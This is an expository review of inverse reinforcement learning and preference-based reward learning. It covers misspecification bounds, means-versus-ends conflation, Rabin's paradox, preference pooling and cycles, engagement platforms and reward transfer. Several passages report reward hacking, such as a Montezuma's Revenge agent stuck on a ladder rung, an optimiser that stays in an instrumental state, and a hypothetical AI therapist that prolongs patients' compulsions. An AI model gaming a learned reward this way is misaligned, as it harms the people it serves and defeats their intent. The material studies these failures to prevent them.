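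### Grids, landings and ten human pilots

Hong and colleagues' experiments are more informative. They used three grids with a goal worth 3, a nearer stop worth 1, lava squares, and a 30% chance that any move would go astray. The analyst had to infer the goal's value. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of going astray, which made them too keen on the distant goal. Others discounted too steeply and settled for the stop. On every grid, small divergences in behaviour came with small errors in the inferred value, and the errors grew less than proportionally with the divergence. The same false belief caused a larger error on one grid than on the others, but it also changed behaviour more there, so divergence predicted the error better than the size of the bias did.

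They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which a pilot steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown here was the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated pilots misjudged the power of their engines, and others had not finished learning to fly.

In the last test, ten people played the game, and the researchers trained a policy to imitate their pooled flights. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The analyst's model followed the imitated policy with some probability and a near-optimal pilot otherwise. As that probability rose, the inferred pad position became steadily more accurate, with no sign that a small error in the model could ruin the inference.

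This is good evidence for tasks with one unknown number, the only kind these experiments tested. The human test also improved the model by mixing in the policy that the model was meant to approximate. Real modelling improves less steadily, because a psychologist who corrects for one bias may expose another that used to cancel it, and the fit can get worse before it gets better.

### Which mistakes the standard models tolerate

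By contrast, Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume the analyst knows the person's whole policy, and they allow any reward function. They then ask which departures from the assumed model leave the conclusion intact.

An analyst who only wants to find the optimal policies can tolerate larger errors about behaviour than one who wants to rank all policies. Assuming Boltzmann rationality will always identify the right optimal policies if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. This covers a wide range of people, though not Alice, who kept putting off her paper when working would have been better. The analyst can be sure of ranking all policies correctly only if the person really is Boltzmann-rational and the analyst is wrong about nothing except possibly $\beta$. Suppose someone picks the best of three options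 50% of the time, the second best 10% and the worst 40%. The fitted reward ranks the best option first but reverses the other two, so an analyst relying on it would choose the worst option if the best were unavailable.

With unlimited data and no fixed scale for rewards, a wrong $\beta$ only rescales the fitted reward. It can do real harm when data are scarce or the candidate rewards have a fixed scale, as overestimating $\beta$ did in the experiments by Ghosal and colleagues.

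Skalse and Abate prove that the model of perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no misspecification of any kind. They also prove that if the fitted reward must have exactly the right optimal policies, none of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. However, they expected a nearly correct discount factor to give a nearly correct reward.

### A hundredth of a discount factor

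*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a measure of distance between rewards to show that, in the worst case, small errors about behaviour can cause large errors in the fitted reward.

Their distance ignores differences between rewards that never affect which policy is better. One is *potential shaping*, which adds some reward early and subtracts an equivalent amount later. Another is moving reward between an action's possible results without changing the action's average reward. After removing these differences, they scale both rewards to length one and take half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. It is small exactly when optimising one reward in place of the other can do little harm, relative to the gap between the best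 and worst policies.

They prove that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible. The theorem applies to optimal, Boltzmann-rational and most other models with exponential discounting, in any environment where actions make a difference. They leave open whether the same is true of hyperbolic discounting. A guarantee of 0.5 is worthless because an analyst could get it without any data by choosing a reward of zero everywhere, which is exactly 0.5 away from every reward under which some policies do better than others.

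A small example based on theirs shows how this happens. A person can go straight to a destination or pass through a stop on the way. Going straight is worth 1 and the detour is worth 0. The person's discount factor is 0.99, but the analyst assumes 0.98. The true reward fits the person's behaviour, and so does one that gives $-980$ for the first leg of the detour and 1,000 for the second. Under the analyst's assumption these cancel, since $-980+0.98\times1000=0$, so both rewards predict the same choices. But with the correct discount factor, the detour is worth $-980+990=10$ under the second reward, and a system that maximises that reward will always take the detour.

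Wrong dynamics cause the same problem. Suppose a person walks on a slippery floor, where trying to go right moves them right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. Trying to go right earns an average reward of 1 if each result is worth 1, but also if going straight right is worth −1 and each diagonal is worth 2. The person's behaviour on this floor is consistent with both rewards, but on a floor with good grip, only the first gives any reason to go right.

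An algorithm that prefers small rewards would avoid the payment of 1,000 here, but true rewards can also involve large costs and benefits that nearly cancel. For example, if someone spends 980 on training that will bring in 1,000 one year later, a difference of a few hundredths in the discount factor can determine whether the training is worthwhile.

### Why both sets of results hold

In Hong and colleagues' grids, the analyst knew the reward everywhere except at the goal. Suppose a stop worth 1 is available immediately and a goal worth 3 is ten steps away. If the person's discount factor is 0.99 and the analyst assumes 0.98, the fitted value of the goal is $3\times(0.99/0.98)^{10}$, or about 3.32. The error of 0.01, which could reverse the best route in the previous example, makes this estimate 11% too high. The fit can adjust only the goal's value, so it cannot add large rewards that cancel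 each other out.

Strong log-concavity can't hold if two different rewards predict the same behaviour, because the likelihood is then equally high at both and can't bend downwards between them for every action. In a space that includes potential shaping, $c$ is therefore zero and Hong and colleagues' bound becomes infinite. Skalse and Abate criticise them for assuming that a single reward fits best, which is rarely true in practice, and for leaving log-concavity mostly unexamined. Both criticisms are fair, but they limit where the theorem applies and don't make it wrong.

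The two groups also measure error differently. Suppose a person picks A over B 50.1% of the time and the analyst's slightly wrong data show 49.9%. The fitted reward gap between A and B is then −0.004 instead of 0.004. This error is negligible under Hong and colleagues' squared distance, but Skalse and Abate's distance is 1, the maximum, because the ranking has reversed. Skalse and Abate use reversals like this to prove that no continuous behavioural model can guarantee a good inference when the observed policy is even slightly wrong. The squared distance is the more sensible measure if the person barely cares which option they get. But a person who cares a great deal and chooses very noisily would produce the same 50.1%, and in that case the reversal is serious.

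Conversely, a harmless rescaling of every reward can create a large squared distance, but Skalse and Abate's distance stays at zero.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025), a thesis that extends this work, examines which extra assumptions would help. Restricting both the true reward and the algorithm's output to the same narrow family of rewards can help. A better rule for choosing among equally good fits barely helps if the true reward could be anything, and neither does knowing more about the true reward if the algorithm can still return anything. For instance, if only one transition in the environment carries a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. If rewards depend on the action taken but not on where it leads, the slippery-floor example can't arise. Fixing the overall size of the reward is not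 enough, because a large reward can still consist almost entirely of amounts that cancel out.

The size of those payments relative to the rest of the reward does matter. If the discount error in the detour example were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the payments would have to be ten times larger to have the same effect. An analyst with good reason to rule out such extreme rewards can expect small errors to stay fairly small. Without such a reason, the worst case is still possible, however closely the model matches behaviour.

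Reward models that score a chatbot's whole answer need no discount factor, but how people weigh the future can still affect the judgements these models are trained on, because people often prefer something for what it will lead to.

### Means mistaken for ends

Someone who orders vegetables instead of ice cream may like vegetables more, or may dislike them but want to be healthy. An assistant that infers a taste for vegetables will keep serving them, though the person might have preferred a healthier ice cream. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that with even a slight confusion of means with ends, the policy that is best under the fitted reward can be the worst under the true reward.

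They distinguish the *reward* of a state, $r(s)$, from its *value*, $V_*(s)$, which is the total reward an optimal agent can expect from that state onwards, measured relative to its long-run average. A fitted reward $\hat r$ conflates the two to degree $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, if up to shifting and positive scaling

$$\hat r=(1-\kappa)\,r+\kappa\,V_*$$

Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. Whenever it tries to leave, it has a small probability $\epsilon$ of reaching an instrumental state, where the reward is $-1$. It can stay there and receive $-1$ again at every step, or move to the terminal goal, where it receives $M$ and then returns to the common state.

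Let $M=20$ and $\epsilon=1/100$. An agent that always moves on takes 102 steps per cycle on average and earns 19, so its average reward is 0.186, the best possible. An agent that stays in the instrumental state averages −1, the worst possible. Suppose the fitted reward is correct for the other two states but gives the instrumental state +1 instead of −1. Moving on then earns 21 per cycle, an average of 0.206, while staying earns 1 at every step, so an agent that optimises the fitted reward stays in the instrumental state.

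The true conflation formula gives a similar result. Relative to the common state, the goal has a value of 19.81 and the instrumental state 18.63, since an agent in the instrumental state is one step from the prize. With the common state fixed at zero, the average rewards are as follows.

| Policy | True reward | Fitted, $\kappa=0.05$ | Fitted, $\kappa=0.1$ | Fitted, $\kappa=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
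| Always move on | 0.186 | 0.196 | 0.205 | 0.377 |
| Stay in the instrumental state | −1 | −0.019 | 0.963 | 18.63 |

The agent switches at about $\kappa=0.061$. When $M$ is large and $\epsilon$ is small, the threshold is roughly $1/M+\epsilon$, so larger and rarer prizes make the agent switch at a smaller $\kappa$. With a prize of 1,000 and $\epsilon=1/10{,}000$, a conflation of about 0.1% is enough to cause the switch. The agent can collect the fitted reward for being close to the goal at every step, but it can reach the goal only once per cycle.

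At $\kappa=0.1$ the largest error in the fitted reward is about 2 on a scale from −1 to 20, which is modest by Hong and colleagues' measure. Their theorem limits how far the fitted reward can be from the true one, but not how badly an optimiser can do given the remaining error.

### How comparisons turn value into reward

Standard reward learning can produce this confusion. Suppose people compare short clips of behaviour and judge each by its reward plus the value of its final state. The standard fit assumes that they count only reward. In the example, a person comparing a step into the instrumental state with a step that stays in the common state picks the first almost every time, because the instrumental state's value is 18.63 higher. The fit can match these choices only by making that state's reward 18.63 higher.

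Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps from the same starting state, and the comparisons link all the states together, the fitted reward equals the value function up to a constant, which is complete conflation. In that case, with $\epsilon=1/100$, the optimiser stays in the instrumental state forever if the prize is above about 1.01. The fit reproduces every choice rate exactly, so collecting more data or checking its predictions on similar comparisons would not reveal a problem. Longer clips contain more actual reward and reduce the conflation, but in this example the conflation has to fall below about 6% to prevent the failure.

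This doesn't contradict the encouraging theorem, because the standard model is not close to correct here. Given the true rewards, it predicts that the person will choose the instrumental step 27% of the time. But the analyst never sees that prediction fail, because the fit adjusts the rewards until the predictions match the person's observed choices.

Knox and colleagues studied a related mistake in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2024). An action's *advantage* is how much better it is than the best available action, so it is zero for optimal actions and negative for all others. An agent that maximises the exact advantage still behaves optimally. But Knox and colleagues found that agents did poorly in several tasks when the learned reward only approximated the advantage. The three-state example suggests why. In the common state, waiting has an advantage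 of −0.186 and moving on has one of zero. If the fit overrates waiting by 0.2, an agent that waits forever gets a higher average score than one that pursues the goal.

A similar failure occurred in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must cross a ladder to fetch a key. An agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained on a learned reward in 2018 climbed to the top rung and stayed there, apparently because the reward model had learned to reward progress towards the key. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem wherever an agent can easily return to promising but unrewarding states but can only rarely return to the states that matter. They imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder whose reward model scores each short spell in which a patient resists a compulsion. A cured patient would leave, so the highest-scoring therapy might keep prompting short spells of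 resistance indefinitely. But their proofs that the optimiser ends up with the worst policy cover only the three-state example, and they acknowledge that real reward models are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value.

Analysts could instead fit a model in which people count what they expect to happen next. Supporters of recovery recommend this kind of improvement, and it would remove the error in the example if the analyst knew those expectations exactly. But the relevant value is the one people expect when they choose, and they may be wrong about it. Someone who walks across town to a noodle shop, not knowing it is closed, values each step for the meal they expect to eat.

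## What is lost when inconsistent choices are put on one scale

### From small bets to large ones

Many people would refuse a 50–50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110. Economists usually explain this by assuming that people maximise *expected utility*, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and that each extra dollar of wealth adds less utility than the one before. Under this explanation, anyone who would refuse that bet at every level of wealth must also refuse a 50–50 bet to lose $1,000 or gain any sum, even a billion dollars (Rabin, 2000, *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*).

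The proof of this result, known as Rabin's calibration theorem, is short in the version that Balter, Chau and Schweizer (2022), in *Rabin's calibration theorem revisited*, give. If $u(w)$ is the utility of having wealth $w$, refusing the bet means that

$$u(w+110)-u(w)\;\le\;u(w)-u(w-100)$$

So the next $110 is worth no more than the last $100. Earlier dollars are worth at least as much as later ones, so the last $100 is worth at most 100/110 of the last $110. Therefore, each block of $110 adds at most 10/11 as much utility as the block below it.

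If the next $110 block of wealth has utility 1, all the blocks above the person's current wealth add up to at most $1+\tfrac{10}{11}+(\tfrac{10}{11})^2+\dots=11$, however rich the person becomes. The blocks below are worth at least 1.1, 1.21, 1.33 and so on, so the first eight, which total $880, are worth more than 12.5. Losing $880 therefore lowers utility by more than any gain could raise it, and losing $1,000 lowers it even further.

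The prediction about large bets comes entirely from the refusals of small bets and the requirement of consistency, just as consistency forced the Bradley-Terry model to predict that A beats C. Plenty of people would refuse the small bet but happily risk $1,000 for an even chance of a million, and a utility function over wealth can match either choice but not both.

One reply is that people care about gains and losses relative to a reference point, not final wealth. If losses count double, losing $100 outweighs gaining $110, but losing $1,000 doesn't outweigh gaining $2,100, so the absurd prediction disappears. *Resolving Rabin's paradox* (Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 77 students, 88% of whom refused an even bet to lose €10 or gain €11. The researchers then described the same final sums in two ways, with roughly even odds in both. When students received €11 and could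 take the bet, 78% refused. When they received €1 and chose between a certain €10 and a gamble paying €21 or nothing, 62% chose the certain €10.

Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that aversion to losses is the only cause of the paradox. That seems a strong conclusion from a 16-point difference in a small sample, especially as most students still avoided the gamble when it involved no losses. But any difference of this kind is a problem for a utility function over final wealth, which must rank the options the same way under both descriptions.

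Cox and Sadiraj (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory*, object that none of this refutes expected utility as such. The theorem applies only if utility depends on final wealth, and they construct utility functions of income under which a person refuses the small bet but still accepts sensible large ones. This is correct, but if utility depends on income alone, the amount a person puts into risky investments doesn't vary with their wealth, which Cox and Sadiraj find implausible. They propose a function of both initial wealth and income instead. An analyst who uses it has to know the person's initial wealth as well as their final wealth.

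A related reply is that people judge each bet on its own, which economists call *narrow framing*. A colleague of the economist Paul Samuelson turned down a 50–50 bet to lose $100 or gain $200. A hundred such bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing anything, so almost everyone would want the package, but someone who is offered one bet a day and judges each on its own might refuse all hundred. Barberis, Huang and Thaler (2003), in *Individual Preferences, Monetary Gambles and the Equity Premium*, compared a wide range of utility functions and argued that only those with narrow framing can easily capture typical attitudes to both small and large gambles.

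If people don't refuse the small bet at every level of wealth, there may be no inconsistency to explain. *Small stakes risk aversion in the laboratory* reports an experiment on a large sample of college students that clearly rejected the assumption that people refuse at every level. Palacios-Huerta and Serrano (2006), in *Rejecting small gambles under expected utility*, also conclude that such refusals are compatible with expected utility theory, after comparing the risk aversion they imply with empirical estimates. But Bleichrodt and colleagues cite an experiment in which most of 41 German students refused to risk €100 for €110 at each of six wealth levels between €3,000 and €110,000.

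The assumption need not cover every level of wealth. Balter and colleagues calculate that someone who refuses the $100 bet throughout a $20,000 range of wealth must, at the bottom of that range, refuse to risk $1,211 for an even chance of winning a million dollars.

### Moral rules at the extremes

Moral judgements may extrapolate just as badly. *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life* (Alexander, 2018) starts from the fact that arm strength and grip strength are closely correlated, yet the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip. The same is true of measures of happiness. Scandinavian countries rank highest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, but Latin American countries rank highest when people report how much positive emotion they feel. Someone who learned the word "happy" from obvious cases, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic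 pain, never had to decide whether it meant rating one's life highly or feeling a lot of positive emotion.

Alexander thinks moral rules also agree in ordinary cases and disagree in extreme ones. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who think in terms of duties all approve of giving to charity and disapprove of stealing from the poor. But if someone rebuilt the world according to one of these rules, the result might horrify followers of the others.

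Suppose every act has a score $x$ for how much happiness it produces and a score $y$ for how well it respects people's wishes, and that in ordinary life the two are always nearly equal. The rules $2x$, $2y$, $x+y$ and $3x-y$ then fit everyday moral judgements equally well. For an act with $x=10$ and $y=-10$, the rules give 20, −20, 0 and 40, respectively. More everyday judgements would not help us choose between the rules.

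The difficulty can also arise within one person. Alexander describes wanting to follow all the rules at once, so that an outcome that perfectly satisfies one rule but violates another seems repugnant. Fitting a single scale to such a person's everyday judgements assigns definite weights to standards the person has never traded off against each other.

The best objection to this argument is that disagreement about what is best can be fairly harmless. If arm and grip strength have a correlation of 0.9, the person with the strongest arm among a million people is about 4.9 standard deviations above average in arm strength and still about 4.4 above average in grip strength. Moral rules might diverge in the same way, so their followers would disagree about which paradise to build but find any of them very good. They also agree about many extreme cases, such as torturing everyone. Alexander concedes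 that the metaphor of diverging tails may be wrong for morality, where one rule's ideal can be abominable under another. But his examples, such as filling the universe with rats on heroin, are caricatures that few followers of any moral theory would accept.

Whether the objection works depends on why the rules agree in ordinary life. Arm and grip strength both depend on muscle, so they are likely to stay correlated. Happiness and respect for people's wishes may be correlated largely because it is hard to make people happy against their will, and a technology that made this easy would end the correlation.

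Kwa and colleagues proved their favourable result for light-tailed errors under a similar condition, that the errors are independent of true value. Suppose instead that errors with a standard deviation of 2 affect only options worth between −1 and 1, and that true values follow a standard normal distribution. Nearly every option with a very high score is then worth 1 or less, even though the score is exactly right for every option worth more than 1.

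### One score for many people

Reward models usually pool judgements from many people with different standards. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is, what instructions they had, or a passing mistake. They prove that if every pair of options is compared equally often, and the model can give each option any score, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the options by *Borda count*, which is an option's average chance of beating the others.

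With many pairs, the model can't match every observed choice rate, but at the best fit each option's total predicted win rate equals its total observed win rate. Options with higher scores have higher predicted win rates, so the scores rank the options in the same order as their observed totals.

Suppose each annotator is consistent, but 60% of them rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

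| Answer | Wins against the others | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% | 0 |

A majority prefers A to each alternative, but the fit puts B first and predicts that A beats B only 42% of the time. Without C in the data, A would have come first, so adding an answer that everyone thinks is worse than B reverses the order of A and B. The 60% group could also make A come first by lying. If they claimed to prefer C to B, the Borda counts would be 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B.

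B is a defensible choice here because nobody ranks it last. Whether it is the better one depends on how much each group cares, which the comparisons don't measure. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises applicants to American colleges. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the reward model learns to give that information a low score. The few who need it may lose far more than the rest gain. The fit ranks options by average utility when people's departures from the average follow the same well-behaved distribution for every option. But in general, no method that uses only comparisons can guarantee that ranking, even with unlimited data.

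Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested for the problem on a public dataset in which annotators judged half of the answer pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They measured how often a reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The rate was 52% for a model trained on the helpfulness data, 4% for one trained on the harmlessness data, and 25% for one trained on both. On ordinary prompts, the harmlessness model picked the more helpful answer about half the time, which is about as often as chance.

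One remedy is to fit a distribution of scores to each answer instead of a single number. A wide distribution indicates that the judgements depend on information missing from the model's input. By one measure, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two datasets were mixed.

Although the distributional models detected the conflict, their average scores favoured the harmful answer slightly more often than the standard model's scores did. Ranking answers by a very pessimistic score, the bottom 1% of each distribution, cut the rate at which the better version preferred the harmful answer from 32% to 13%. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. These tests covered reward models scoring fixed pairs of answers, not chatbots trained with those models. *Pareto-Optimal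 Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) points out that the method also does not record who made each judgement, so it cannot learn that the same annotator who liked one answer disliked another.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average utility this kind of pooling can lose. They assume that each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and follows a Bradley-Terry model with the same $\beta$. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the highest available average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

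Suppose $\beta=10$ and 10% of people value an answer G at 1, while everyone else values it at 0. Everyone values another answer, E, at 0.025. People who don't care about G choose E 56% of the time, and those who do care almost never choose E, so E wins 50.6% of all comparisons. A reward model fitted to these comparisons ranks E first, although G's average utility is four times as high. The minority's strong preference affects the data little more than one half as strong would, because either would lead them to choose G almost every time.

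Gölz and colleagues prove that for large $\beta$ no method can guarantee a distortion much below $\beta/2$, which is 5 in this example. *Nash learning from human feedback*, which doesn't reduce preferences to one scale, achieves that limit. Standard reward learning has a distortion of at least about $\beta$. When a KL constraint keeps the policy near a reference model, its distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$ or even be unbounded, depending on which pairs people compare. These are worst-case results, so they don't measure how much a typical reward model loses. They do show that only part of the loss is avoidable, at least when comparisons are the only data.

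### Keeping the cycles

Pooling can also create a cycle that no individual annotator has. If a third of them rank the options ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of these three preferences, so the three rates add up to at most 200% in a population of consistent people. The agent from the opening example just exceeds this limit, at 210%. A 60% cycle in pooled data would be no evidence that anyone is inconsistent, because its rates add up to only 180%.

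If many annotators each picked one of the six possible rankings of three options at random, the majority preferences in their pooled data would form a cycle about 9% of the time. Shared tastes usually make cycles rarer.

Cycles also occur when language models act as judges. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu and colleagues (2025) found enough cycles that the ranking of chatbots depended on which one was the baseline. They then compared every chatbot with every other and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results. This brought the ranking closer to one based on human votes, raising a standard measure of rank agreement from 82.1% to 86.3%. A single scale can therefore still be useful for ranking when the judge's preferences contain cycles, provided the comparisons cover all the pairs.

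Nash learning, which Munos and colleagues introduced, fits a model that predicts which of two answers wins without first scoring each one. It then looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. A Bradley-Terry fit to all the pairs ranks A first, so a system that maximises the fitted score always produces A, even though A usually loses to C. Without a KL limit, the Nash policy produces C two thirds of the time and A and B a sixth of the time each, and no answer beats this mixture more than half the time.

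Guarding against every opponent can mean winning less often against a particular one. Against a reference policy that produces each answer equally often, always producing A would win 60% of contests, while the Nash policy wins only 50%, counting identical answers as half a win. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, describe Nash learning as inherently pessimistic because it optimizes against the worst possible opponent, and question whether that is the right aim for a chatbot, which has no opponent.

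One proposed alternative is repeated revision. The system starts with an answer from the reference model and repeatedly draws a replacement, with a higher chance of drawing answers that people would prefer to the current one. In this example, with the log-odds of each preference as its strength, the process settles at 42% A, 21% B and 37% C.

Koriyama and Liang prove that when preferences almost fit a single scale, both their method and Nash learning stay close to ordinary reward learning. The first step of each method is nearly the same as optimising an average-preference reward, and cycles in the preferences affect the result only from the second step on. Most of the effect of small departures from a single scale appears within two steps, so a developer who doubts that cycles matter much can check by running two steps.

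A different approach is to keep the single scale and add a separate term for cycles. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, model the log-odds of preferring answer $i$ to answer $j$ as

$$s_{ij}=\underbrace{r_i-r_j}_{\text{ranking}}+\underbrace{v_i^\top W v_j}_{\text{cycle}}$$

where $r_i$ is an ordinary score, $v_i$ is a list of numbers describing the answer, and the matrix $W$ satisfies $W^\top=-W$, so that swapping the two answers reverses the sign. In the example, the scores are 0.60 for A, 0 for C and −0.60 for B, and the cycle term adds 1.00 to the log-odds of each step around the loop. For A against B this gives $1.20+1.00=2.20$, or 90%. For B against C and for C against A it gives $-0.60+1.00=0.40$, or 60%.

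Some earlier models had only the cycle term. Huang and colleagues prove that such a model, whatever its fixed size, can fail to represent an answer that beats every member of a cycle. Adding an ordinary score fixes this, because a high enough score outweighs the cycle term.

On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model can pick the best of several answers, the hybrid model averaged 57.6% with a small base model, compared with 55.9% for Bradley-Terry and 56.4% for the best model with only a cycle term. With a larger base model, its lead over Bradley-Terry was smaller (71.0% to 70.1%), and its mathematics score fell from 64.5% to 60.1%.

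The improvement was larger when Huang and colleagues used the preference models to train a chatbot. On Arena-Hard, where a language model judges responses to difficult prompts, the hybrid had a win rate of 46.8%, against 40.9% for Bradley-Terry. But that version also used a new training schedule, which emphasises the ranking early and brings in the cycles later. Its results depended on tuning, and the older, fixed schedule did better on one test with the larger preference model.

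It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from real cycles, since a more flexible model may fit better even if no one's preferences are cyclic. The method's theory assumes that the vectors $v_i$ average to zero, but in the trained model they did not, so Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cycle term may have picked up some ordinary ranking information. In the experiment that tested cycles directly, they had built the cycles into the data themselves.

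### Engagement and what users want

A person's conflicting impulses can matter even when their choices contain no cycle. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) studies a platform that wants to make its users happy but judges their happiness by how much they use it. Each user has an impulsive side, which sometimes keeps them scrolling, and a reflective side, which weighs the platform's benefits against other uses of their time.

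In a simplified version of their model, the first post in a session is worth 5 to the user's reflective side, later posts are worth nothing, and each post takes time worth 1. The reflective side wants to leave after the first post, but after each post, impulse makes the user read another with probability $p$. The average session then lasts $1/(1-p)$ posts and has a net value of $5-1/(1-p)$. At $p=0.5$, the user reads two posts on average and gains 3. If more tempting posts raise $p$ to 0.8, the user reads five on average and gains nothing. Above 0.8, a user who foresees how the session will go is better off not opening the app, so engagement rises with $p$ up to that point and then drops to zero.

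Longer sessions can also benefit the user. If the first four posts are each worth 5 and $p$ is 0.5, the user again reads five posts on average, but now gains 15. A platform that fits one utility to time spent can't distinguish this user from the one who gains nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues show more generally that whether higher engagement helps users depends on how the content was changed to increase it. Asking users might reveal whether they benefit, but collecting more engagement data of the same kind won't.

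In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 and asked them to rate two sets of tweets without knowing which was which. One set had about ten tweets that the platform's engagement-based algorithm had chosen for that user, and the other had about ten that a chronological feed would have shown. Among political tweets, 62% of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm chose, and said they felt worse about their political opponents after reading them.

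The audit is better evidence about political content than about the whole feed, since users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall. It also measured single sets of tweets, so it can't show the effects of using either feed for months. Ranking the tweets instead by whether users said they wanted to see more like them reduced anger and hostility, but also tended to favour tweets from the user's own political side. What users say they want is also a single measure, and maximising it could mean they hear less from people they disagree with.

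## Whether a fitted reward carries over to new environments

The main promise of inverse reinforcement learning is that a fitted reward will still work in new environments where a copied policy would fail. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives the example of using one car's demonstrations in one city to train a different car in another. The streets and the handling differ, so the first driver's actions are a poor guide, but the criteria for good driving should be much the same. The reward can fail to carry over even if the demonstrator is perfectly rational and the analyst has unlimited data, because many rewards explain the same behaviour, and optimizing them may produce different behaviour in a new environment.

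### A reward for turning left

A robot stands at a junction. Turning left takes it to a room with a reward of 10, turning right takes it to an empty room, and either turn ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, turning left is worth 9 and turning right is worth 0.

*Potential shaping* assigns every state $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

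$$\hat r(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Each step adds a discounted potential that the next step subtracts. Over a whole route, only $-\Phi$ of the starting state remains. This term is the same for every route from that state, so the best policy doesn't change.

If the valuable room has a potential of 10 and everything else has 0, the shaped reward is 9 for turning left and 0 for being in the room. Turning left is still worth 9 and turning right is still worth 0, so no demonstration at this junction can distinguish the two rewards.

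Then builders swap the corridors, so that right leads to the valuable room. Under the true reward, the robot should now turn right. But if the analyst assigned the shaped reward to the action, the fitted reward still gives 9 for turning left, so it reproduces the old policy and the robot goes to the empty room.

The analyst could instead attach the 9 to arriving in the valuable room, which would still work after the swap. But turning left never led to the empty room before the building work, so a fitted reward that depends on where an action leads can assign that event any value. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) treats impossible events like this as a special case of moving reward between an action's possible results, the ambiguity behind the earlier slippery floor example. Skalse proves that when rewards may depend on the next state,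 the fitted reward can be essentially unconstrained in a new environment.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

One remedy is to make the reward depend only on the current state. Such a reward can explain the robot's choice at the junction only by assigning a higher value to one room than the other, not by rewarding the left turn itself. This explanation still holds after the swap.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built this restriction into a practical algorithm. A neural network learns to tell the expert's steps from those of a learner, and the learner adjusts its policy to fool the network. Without restrictions, the network's score converges to the advantage of each action under the expert's policy, which is a heavily shaped reward. Fu and colleagues therefore split the score into

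$$f(s,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

The second part absorbs the shaping, and the analyst keeps only $g$. This $g$ provably equals the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and all the states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

In one test, a wall moved so that the route to a goal went round the other side. The state-only reward guided a new policy to the goal, while the other learned rewards encouraged the old path, which was now blocked. In another, the researchers shrank and disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant". A policy trained on the state-only reward scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward and −59 for a policy copied from the healthy ant. The learned reward therefore closed about half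 the gap between the copied policy and the one trained on the true reward. However, a state-only reward can't express a preference about actions, such as saving energy. On one running task that involved no transfer, restricting the reward to states lowered the score from 1,840 to 892.

Several later groups found that rewards learned with this method transferred poorly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, blame the training algorithm those groups used, which gives the learner a bonus for acting randomly. They argue that the bonus lets information about the expert's policy leak into the learned reward. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used one algorithm to learn the reward and another to train on it in the new environment. In five transfers between mazes or between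 simulated ants with different legs, the results came close to those from training on the true reward.

These two papers also replace the linking condition with a condition on the matrix $P$ of average movements between states under the expert's policy. The rank of $P-I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, must be one less than the number of states. The second paper proves that large random matrices almost always satisfy this condition.

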